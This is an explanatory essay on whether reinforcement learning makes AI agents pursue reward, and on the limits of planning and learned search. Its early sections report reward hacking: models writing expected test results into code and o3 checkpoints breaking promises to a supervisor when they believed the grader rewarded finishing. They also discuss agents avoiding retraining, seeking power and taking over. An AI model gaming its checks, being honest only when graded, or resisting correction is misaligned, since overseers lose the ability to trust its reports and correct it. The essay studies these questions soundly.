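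Branwen seems right about what the search converges to. But AlphaZero's world model contains only the board, so reward and winning are always the same for it, and it cannot consider tampering with the score. It maximises its objective without being a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The agents that LeCun, Sutton and Silver propose would model the wider world and evaluate plans in it, so Turner's argument about the REINFORCE update gives little reassurance about them.

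The essay's analysis only partly covers language models. Developers train them with descendants of REINFORCE, which the essay covers, but the networks have already learned from human text what rewards and graders are. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed that starting point.

### Ignoring reward is not the same as being safe

Turner's essay explains why reward does not determine what an agent values, which also makes it harder for designers to know what it will value. An agent that does not care about reward may still not care about people, as Byrnes argues more broadly. For example, a robot that values clean rooms could treat people as a source of rubbish.

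In his explanation, the robot leaves the reward button alone to protect its values, which also gives it a motive to avoid retraining. Pope remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the button for this reason, and described this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. Shard theory therefore removes one route to danger, the pursuit of reward for its own sake, but any agent whose shards make it plan far ahead would still have instrumental goals.

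### Revisions since 2025

By 2025, language models often cheated on their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this had refuted him. He replied in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (Turner, 2025) that "reward hacking" covers both reward optimisation, such as overwriting the reward function, and specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test results into its code. He said that nearly all observed cases were specification gaming. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model step by step towards changing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, by his count.

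He has since withdrawn one argument from 2022, which assumed that an agent would form its values before it learned what reward was. A language model has already learned this when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, partly because the models' training text also includes claims that clever AIs pursue reward.

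Commenters on Turner's 2025 post doubted that the distinction matters much in practice. One thought OpenAI's o3 was not pursuing reward itself but was trying to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. If that tendency grew, it could be dangerous for much the same reasons as pursuing reward.

Specification gaming seems to increase with reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning and finds that in every pair the trained model exploited flaws in its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. But a faulty reward need not be the cause. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that training a model on documents about reward hacking is enough to make it game its tasks.

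Turner had said that researchers lacked a reliable way to test why a model acted as it did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, supplied a partial one. The researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the other copy learns the reverse. Neither style is better, so if both copies use the style they were taught the grader rewards, beliefs about the grader are affecting the model's behaviour. Because the leadership prefers the other style in each case, the model can't simply be assuming that its developers want whatever the grader rewards.

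The team applied this test to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, all taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader's style grew during training, while their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming problems but weaker on longer agentic ones.

The researchers then ran the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

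| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader is said to reward finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader is said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as in the 87 per cent condition. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, so the checkpoint's honesty appears to have depended on being graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives another example, in which a late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

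These results count against the claim that current models show only specification gaming, because the checkpoints changed their behaviour depending on what they believed about the grader. But Højmark and colleagues do not establish whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and they stress that the tendency may vary between contexts. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

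### Predictions that separate the two views

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser unless designers set out to make one. He would accept that he was wrong if a trained system chose reward over task completion more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied situations, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 results do not meet this standard, because the model that broke its promise still completed its task and did not interfere with the grading process. He also predicts that nobody will show such behaviour arising from reinforcement learning alone, for example in a model that has never read about AI.

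| Test | If training produces context-dependent tendencies | If training produces a reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can get reward without doing the task, or do the task without reward | It usually does the task | It reliably takes the reward |
| It learns from a description about a source of reward it has never tried | It changes little, unless training has already tied its behaviour to beliefs about reward | It pursues the new source as soon as that pays |
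| Designers train it on more varied tasks | It gains more tendencies, many of them tied to particular situations | It pursues reward in more and more situations |
| It knows that nobody will grade the result | It mostly carries on as before | It stops doing the task unless the task serves it in some other way |
| Its training text contains nothing about AI | It is less likely to pursue reward | It still comes to pursue reward |

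The experiment with invented documents comes close to testing how an agent responds to an untried source of reward. Like a reward maximiser, the late checkpoint responded to descriptions of a grader it had never encountered, but it did so mainly in coding tasks like those on which it was trained with reward. A reward maximiser should respond in the same way in situations far from its training, whereas an agent with a set of context-dependent tendencies would not.

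## How far simulation can reach and what learning adds

A planner can only carry out a plan it has found, whether that plan is a route to a new address or a way to take over the dispatch computer. The reach of search therefore matters both to people who want to build agents on planning and to people who fear what those agents would do. Outside very small worlds, no planner can check every possible plan. How much this limits planners is an open question, because learned policies and value functions can guide the search.

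### Counting plans

An agent with ten possible actions at each step has 100 plans of two steps and 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps. A computer that simulated a billion plans per second would need about 3,170 years to try all the 20-step plans. Each further step multiplies the time by ten, so a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further ahead in the same time.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players' moves, so there are roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, possible games. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives around 10³⁶⁰ possible games.

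These figures count sequences, but many sequences lead to the same state. Suppose the ten-action agent lives in a world of 1,000 states, where taking an action in a given state always has the same result. Dynamic programming finds the best plan exactly by working backwards from the end. It records the best score the agent can reach from each state with one step left, then with two, and so on. Each entry requires comparing ten actions, so the 20-step problem takes 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 calculations.

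The table method fails when there are too many states. If a robot has to track 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each door is open, its world has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) states, which makes the table as unworkable as the list of plans.

### What the theorems rule out

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, analyzed how hard planning is in general. If the agent always knows which state it is in, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But that size is measured by the full list of states, so the result is little help when there are 10³⁰ of them. They also showed that the problem is P-complete, so spreading the work over many processors is unlikely to speed it up greatly unless every action has only one possible result.

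If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Researchers think such problems are even less likely to have a polynomial-time solution than NP-complete problems, such as many kinds of scheduling. The agent has to plan for everything it might later observe, and for what each observation would imply about the parts it cannot see.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely could not follow the best policy in every partly observed environment with a practical amount of memory and computing per decision. This limit also applies to trained policies, because training is a form of computation in advance. Searching only for policies with short descriptions is somewhat easier in theory, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places that problem in a class, NP^PP, for which nobody has an efficient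 method either.

Some planning problems give an agent only probabilistic information about its state and set no fixed limit on the number of steps. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) prove in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. The theorem doesn't apply when the number of steps is limited, as for a courier that must deliver within 20 steps. Even without a limit, an agent that discounts future rewards can come as close as it likes to the best return. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1 to the return.

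All these theorems concern exact solutions to the worst cases. They do not settle whether an agent can find a good plan on an ordinary street. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gives a more encouraging theorem about near-optimal plans, for a planner that needs only a simulator. The planner simulates each action several times from the current state, then does the same from each state it reaches, until it gets to the horizon.

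Suppose the courier robot has four exits at each junction, and each move can lead to a million possible arrangements of pedestrians. A complete look-ahead tree of three steps has (4 × 1,000,000)³ = 6.4 × 10¹⁹ branches. If the robot samples ten arrangements per exit, the tree has (4 × 10)³ = 64,000 branches. Kearns and colleagues prove that sampling such a tiny fraction of the tree is enough to choose near-optimal actions, although a strong guarantee takes far more than ten samples per exit.

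This planner's running time doesn't depend on the number of states, but Kearns and colleagues note that it still grows exponentially with the horizon. Over the 44 steps of the discounting example, even one sample for each of four actions gives 4⁴⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁶, branches. Sampling reduces the branching that comes from chance but not from the agent's own choices.

### The ideal planner that nobody can run

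Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he proposed in 2000, is a definition of the best possible planner for an agent that starts without a world model. It treats every computer program that could have produced its observations as a possible world. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight

w(q) = 2^(−ℓ(q))

so that shorter explanations count for more. AIXI then considers every sequence of future actions and observations up to its horizon, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights.

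Suppose a robot has seen a traffic light alternate between red and green. If the program "alternate forever" is 20 bits long and "alternate until Tuesday, then stay red" is 30, the first gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the second. The robot expects the light to keep alternating but does not rule out a change.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can tell which will eventually reproduce the observations and which will run forever without doing so. Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which is limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. It uses only those proven not to overstate their expected reward. Its computing time per decision is still about t × 2ˡ, or about 10³⁰ × t for programs of 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of text.

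In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) built a practical approximation of AIXI by allowing only a simple family of world models and sampling possible futures instead of listing them all. Their agent learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man from experience. AIXI is useful to theorists as a standard, and safety researchers often have an agent like it in mind when they describe a pure maximiser, but it provides no estimate of how close a real machine can get to that standard.

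### Chaos

More computing doesn't help a planner whose predictions fail for lack of information. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, works this out for a ball that bounces between three discs without friction. With discs of radius R and gaps of length L, each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's path by at least 2L/R. For R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm the factor is 5, so after n bounces an initial error e₀ has become at least

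eₙ = 5ⁿ e₀

Solving for n gives the number of bounces before the error reaches a given size e:

n = log(e / e₀) / log 5

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Here e is 2 cm, which is large enough that the ball may miss a disc altogether.

| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
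| Diameter of an atom (0.1 nanometre) | 11.9 |

Making the launch a thousand times more precise extends the prediction by about four bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from setting the ball's position and speed much beyond atomic precision, so no intelligence can predict the thirteenth bounce.

People nevertheless differ greatly in skill at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that returns it. Each catch removes the accumulated error, much as replanning at every step does for a planner.

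*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that an agent can sometimes remove the chaos. For example, a double pendulum swings unpredictably, but rapid vibration holds it upright. The post also objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to people, who plan successfully in a world full of chaotic systems. The important question is how much predictable structure people have left undiscovered, which the pinball example can't answer. In a forum discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a commenter argued more generally that the more control an agent has over outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts.

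### Barak and Edelman on the value of long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman base an argument about AI takeover on the difficulty of prediction. They argue that better information processing helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. Sophisticated weather models do much better than simple ones for a few days, but further ahead every method falls back to the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict.

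Barak and Edelman distinguish AI systems with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, from systems that pursue strategies over years. People can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but they can only find out whether a ten-year strategy works by carrying it out. In a struggle for control, the long-term system would face people equipped with short-term AI, which could do most of the engineering, hacking and defence. Barak and Edelman compare a company run by an AI with one run by a person who has AI engineers and advisers, and they doubt that the AI-run company would have a decisive advantage.

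Part of their evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored about 1.2. If information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, the most successful leaders would come from the extreme top of the range. However, in the same data the chief executives' average score rises with company size, starting at 0.4 standard deviations above average for firms with 10 to 24 employees. This suggests that ability matters more as decisions get bigger, although such tests provide little evidence about abilities far outside the human range.

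They also expect training by reward to struggle with long tasks, because the chance of success shrinks with every step, as in LeCun's calculation about long answers. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an agent completes 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it almost never receives a useful reward. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, which would give those systems little reason to form long-term goals. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, but developers have since applied it widely to language models. The calculation also leaves out recovery from mistakes, as LeCun's does, and credit for partial progress.

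### Why a planner may not need the best plan

The theorems and the counting argument both describe how much computation it takes to find the best plan, but agents rarely need the best plan to succeed. The hardest cases are also unlike the ones people usually face. Chess on boards of arbitrary size is provably intractable, yet programs running on laptops beat every human player on the usual board while examining only a tiny part of the game tree.

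Abstraction can also make a long plan short, as in LeCun's trip to Paris. Suppose the agent with 10²⁰ possible plans has ten landmarks to choose from at each of three intermediate stages. It must find the best way from its start to each of the first ten landmarks, between every pair of landmarks in successive stages, and from each of the last ten to its goal. That makes 10 + 100 + 100 + 10 = 220 stretches of five steps each. With 10⁵ plans per stretch, the agent simulates 22 million plans, which takes the same computer about a fiftieth of a second. The agent needs good landmarks because it overlooks any plan that avoids all of them.

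Experiments with learned world models show the same effect. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) used the cross-entropy method to plan actions in four simulated control tasks. On every task, two rounds of search towards an intermediate target succeeded more often than 30 rounds towards the final goal.

A planner in a contest needs only to plan better than its rival. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Over most of the range, an agent with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of their games. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a much simpler contest, where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. The advantage in Hex holds even when both players are far from perfect play, but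 it disappears once both play perfectly, as the best agents did on boards up to 9 × 9.

This weakens the inference from chaos to safety, because a planner that can predict six bounces has an advantage over one that can predict three, even though neither can predict 13. It doesn't refute Barak and Edelman's comparison, because people with good short-term AI might also predict six. That depends on whether people can divide a long contest into tasks that short-term systems can do and that people can check, which no experiment on Hex can test.

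### Search with learned judgement

AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, shows how learning makes search affordable. Its neural network takes a position and returns two things: a probability for each legal move, and a value between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. Before each move the program carries out several hundred rounds of tree search:

1. It starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree it has built so far, at each position taking the move with the highest score.
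2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it once.
3. It passes the value back along the path and updates the average value of every move it took on the way.
4. After the last round, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The score in the first step is

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the move's average value in the search so far, P is the probability the network gives it, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried. With c = 1, the figures for three moves after 100 rounds might be as follows.

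| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.40 | 0.17 | −0.23 |

The network rated A highest, but B has turned out slightly better in the search, so the program tries B next. It spends little time on C.

Learned probabilities make the tree narrower. A chess program looking ten moves ahead has about 3 × 10¹⁵ sequences to search if it considers all 35 options at each turn, but 59,049 if it considers three. The learned value also makes the tree shallower, because the program can stop after a few moves and use the network's estimate instead of playing on to the end. In its 2018 match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million.

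In training, AlphaZero plays against itself. After each game, it adjusts the network's move probabilities to be closer to how often the search tried each move, and its value estimates to be closer to the game's result. Because the search improves on the network's first choice, the network learns to make the better choice without searching, and the next search starts from a better guess.

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as its world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) presents MuZero, which learns its model instead. One network turns the observation into a list of numbers, a second predicts the next list and the reward from the current list and an action, and a third predicts the move probabilities and the value. MuZero searches as AlphaZero does, but entirely over these lists. Training makes the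 model's predictions of reward, value and moves accurate without requiring it to reconstruct the board or screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed from 2019 on, uses a world model for practice. It repeats four steps:

1. It acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
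2. It trains a world model on the stored experience.
3. Starting from stored states, it imagines trajectories of about 15 steps, in which its policy chooses the actions and the model supplies the results and rewards.
4. It trains a value function on these trajectories, and adjusts the policy towards actions that lead to higher imagined returns.

When Dreamer acts, it applies the policy without any search. The value function estimates the rewards beyond the fifteenth step, so a short imagined trajectory can still teach the policy about distant rewards. Hafner and colleagues reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) that the third version learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Later that year, a fourth version collected diamonds after training only on recorded play. Reaching a diamond takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard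 actions, far more than any planner could search through step by step.

### How much comes from search and how much from training

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared the strength of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, with and without search. It used Elo points, a scale on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search, while the same network without search reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. The 2,130-point gap corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to one.

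The comparison shows what search contributes when the agent chooses a move, but it understates the total contribution because the network had learned its moves from earlier searches. It also applies to only one amount of training. Jones varied both training and search on a 9 × 9 Hex board and found that each tenfold increase in training computation let an agent play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search per move. This held until the agent was doing no search at all.

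Whether more training or more search takes less computation therefore depends on how many decisions the agent will make. Suppose training takes a million units of computation and each decision takes 15. Ten times the training takes nine million more units and saves 14 units per decision, so it reduces total computation after about 643,000 decisions. A company that serves millions of users would choose more training, while a laboratory that wants one difficult answer would choose more search. Jones was surprised that the two were so nearly interchangeable, and suggests this is because search has to solve only the current board position, while training has to cover every position.

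Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, estimated that AlphaZero might have played better with a network up to 100 times as large and the same amount of training compute, if the pattern they found in smaller games also held for chess and Go. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so the search covers fewer positions under a time limit.

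In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) replaced almost all simulation during play with learning. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move in positions from ten million games. To play, the network evaluates every legal move once and chooses the one it rates highest. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

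The network plays without search, but its 15 billion training examples came from Stockfish, which searched for about 50 milliseconds on each. That adds up to some 24 years of computing on one processor. The researchers also let Stockfish choose among the top moves when the network had several overwhelmingly winning ones, because otherwise it sometimes wandered between them without finishing the game. Even the largest network remained weaker than Stockfish. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz and colleagues then added search to a similar transformer and improved its play considerably. The searchless network therefore shows how much of a search a network can store, but it doesn't show that search has become useless.

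Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) explain in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* that a policy network usually falls short of the best available answer because it has to answer in one pass, without checking how well its answer scores. They reduced this shortfall, called the amortisation gap, with a network that proposes an action, receives the slope of the objective at that action and revises its proposal several times. Such a network can also adapt to a changed objective without retraining, as a planner can. In their tests, the gap had little effect on an ordinary policy's final scores but made it worse at collecting good experience.

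### Planning as a teacher

Search can improve an agent by providing better answers for the network to learn from, steering the agent towards more useful experience in training, and choosing the final actions. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2021) switched these uses on and off in MuZero across eight environments, including Atari games, simulated robots, 9 × 9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Planning helped most during training. A shallow search worked as well as a deep one in most environments, though not in some of the hardest reasoning tasks. Planning alone was not enough for the agents to generalise well to new situations.

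Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, take this further with an agent that plans only during training. The agent simulates both a planned sequence of eight actions and what its policy would do, several times each, and follows the plan only if its predicted advantage is more than twice the normal variation in the policy's results. After training, the policy acts without the planner. On three difficult tasks with a robot hand or arm, such as assembling parts, this policy succeeded 53 per cent of the time. The success rate was 32 per cent for policies trained with an agent that always followed the plan, and 8 per cent for those of the underlying agent, which had no planner.

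The result strengthens Hamrick and colleagues' conclusion that planning is valuable as a source of experience. It also shows that more planning is not always better, even in training. But it covers only three tasks, chosen because ordinary learning had stalled on them, and the winning agent also used an extra incentive to explore. One version of that incentive produced only 6 per cent on its own, so the planner seems to account for much of the gain.

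### When a perfect model is not enough

LeCun's programme puts much of its effort into better world models. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, tested how much a planner would gain from a perfect one. They replaced the learned model's predictions with the simulator's true dynamics and kept everything else the same, including the number of candidate plans (300 in each of 30 rounds of search). The agent had to go through a doorway into another room in one task and push a cube to a target in the other.

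| Task | Learned model | True dynamics | Learned model with learned guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |

Even with the true dynamics, the planner failed in 87 attempts at the first task and 139 at the second. The researchers recorded its candidate plans at two points in each attempt, and in 86 and 127 of these failures, respectively, none of the recorded plans reached the goal. When the candidates did include successful plans, the planner almost always ranked one of them first. It could predict and compare plans well enough, but in most failures it had not generated one that worked.

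A short calculation shows why. If a fraction p of all plans reaches the goal and the planner draws n of them independently, the chance that it draws at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one plan in a million succeeds, a planner that draws 9,000 plans independently has about a 0.9 per cent chance of finding one that works, however good its model is. If it draws from a region where one plan in a thousand succeeds, the chance rises to 99.99 per cent. The cross-entropy method does better than independent draws because each round builds on the last, but only after some candidate has scored better than the rest.

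Gao and colleagues supplied the missing guidance with a network trained on demonstrations. The network starts the search from a recorded action sequence that suited a similar situation, and adds its own score to the planner's cost function. The gains were large on these two tasks, but only 2.8 and 0.7 percentage points on two others. A larger search budget might also have helped, but the experiment with true dynamics did not test this.

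Other researchers are trying to direct search to where it helps most. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) sets a separate search budget for each combination of task and world model. In *When to Refine*, Huang (2026) trained a rule that decides after five rounds whether to stop or continue to 15. Over whole episodes, a planner using this rule examined 24 per cent fewer plans than one that always used 15 rounds, and it succeeded in 25 of 32 trials rather than 28. With so few trials, this is weak evidence that the rule saves computation without meaningfully lowering the success rate.

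The need for guidance affects both sides of the safety dispute. A planner that starts from demonstrated actions will mostly consider similar plans, so it is less likely to find the odd, high-scoring ones that worry Byrnes and Turner. Designers can't rely on this as a safeguard, because it results from a limited search budget, and a larger budget lets the search move further from where it started. Even a small search is only as safe as the process that proposes its plans, as Turner's critics pointed out.

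## Whether reward training produces planning inside the network

AlphaZero and MuZero search because their designers wrote a search procedure for them. A network without one might still learn to plan if planning helps it earn reward. This matters to the safety dispute because Turner's argument that trained policies are not maximisers is more reassuring if a network acts from learned habits than if it looks ahead and picks the future it scores highest.

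The standard form of this question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that do well on the training objective. The network it produces is usually not an optimiser, but it could be one, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". They ask when training will produce a mesa-optimiser and what its objective will be.

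Their definition depends on how a system works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. Researchers therefore can't tell from successful behaviour alone whether a network plans, and have to look at its internal computation.

### When learned search would pay

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would favour search. Let P be the total optimisation effort that goes into training, and N the number of different situations the network will face, each of which needs its own behaviour. Training can spend part of its effort, f(x), on giving the network the ability to do x units of search whenever it acts. It spends the rest on ready-made habits, which it has to divide among the N situations. The total optimisation behind the network's behaviour in one situation is then

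(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each unit of search ability takes 20 units of training effort. If the courier robot works in five towns, putting that effort into habits would add 4 units of ability in each town, while putting it into search would add only 1. With 100 towns, habits would add 0.2 in each and search would still add 1. Training search adds more ability once there are more than 20 towns.

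The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common. Real habits often carry over from one town to the next, so they are more worth learning than the formula implies. The model also assumes that training can find a search procedure. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly built search procedure may not help until most of it is in place.

Other features of the training also affect whether a network learns to search. A network that can store intermediate results from one step to the next has more time to search. Pressure towards simple solutions may also favour search, since a general method for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn in one very long maze. A penalty on computing time per decision favours answers prepared in advance over search.

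### What "the network plans" can mean

Saying that a network plans can mean that it has a model of the world, that it uses the model to compare possible futures, or that it compares them according to a goal that stays the same across situations. A network controlling a delivery robot, for example, could have a street map without using it to work out where different routes lead before turning. It could also compare routes by how soon they reach a customer in the town where it was trained, but by something else in a town with unfamiliar doors.

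Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria for saying that a network has learned a world model. A simple function, usually a linear one, must be able to convert the network's activations into a simplified state of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. If an equally simple function can extract that state from the raw input, the network did not learn the model. Researchers can test whether the model affects the output by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

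These criteria do not require a system to be able to simulate the results of actions. They also exclude some systems that perform perfectly. For example, a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, including the effects of its actions.

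The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as part of its input, such as "go to the depot, then the bridge, then the market". A goal can also let the agent succeed by completing either of two sequences. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

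The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ is a failure rate relative to the best. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy alone is enough to calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, the bound gives these values:

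| Goal depth | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must therefore contain a fairly accurate model if its guarantee covers long enough goals. Rare events, such as unusual accidents, are an exception, because an agent can meet the theorem's standard while knowing almost nothing about them. For example, if a transition has a probability of 0.01, then at a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1 the error can be about 0.015, more than the probability itself.

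The proof recovers the model by giving the agent either-or choices. In a simplified version, one exit takes the courier robot to the market with probability 0.7, because roadworks sometimes divert it. An observer who doesn't know this probability tells the robot to use the exit ten times and achieve either "at most k arrivals at the market" or "more than k". The robot's first action must show which one it is attempting.

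When k is 6, "more than six" has a 65 per cent chance of success, so a competent robot chooses it. When k is 7, "at most seven" has a 62 per cent chance, so the robot switches. The observer can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.7, without examining the robot's network. A robot with a δ of 0.1 cannot switch in the wrong place, because the wrong choice at k = 7 would reduce its chance of success from 62 to 38 per cent, far below what the assumption allows.

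The result does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues construct an agent of this kind whose choices are optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could recover the probabilities from those choices.

The researchers also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

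Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a major reason to avoid building world models explicitly. That supports LeCun's design, but Silver and Sutton could reply that an agent trained by reward on enough goals will acquire the model anyway. The theorem doesn't show which route needs fewer resources. It also doesn't apply to agents that see only part of their environment, or to a policy trained for one fixed task, like the courier's Q-table.

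### Why a model is not yet a plan

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Suppose an engineer runs a planner in advance for every goal and every junction, and prints the answers in a book. A robot that followed the book would make the same choices as the planner, so an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its behaviour. But the robot would only look up each answer, without simulating anything.

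In a town with 21 junctions, there are about 17 trillion possible sequences of ten destinations. A network of limited size can't store a separate answer for each, so it has to use what the sequences have in common. A small internal planner would be one way to do this, and general rules that need no simulation might be another. Researchers have to look for signs of planning in the network's computation to tell which it uses.

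### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used an actor-critic method to train a network called DRC on the puzzle game Sokoban. They gave it no world model and no search procedure. Its memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board, and it runs several rounds of computation before each move. DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 84 per cent for an agent designed to simulate future moves with a learned model.

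Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They made the trained DRC network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, and its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. A simpler network showed no such gain. The result suggests that DRC works out its answer over many steps instead of recalling it, but it could be applying rules of thumb repeatedly rather than planning.

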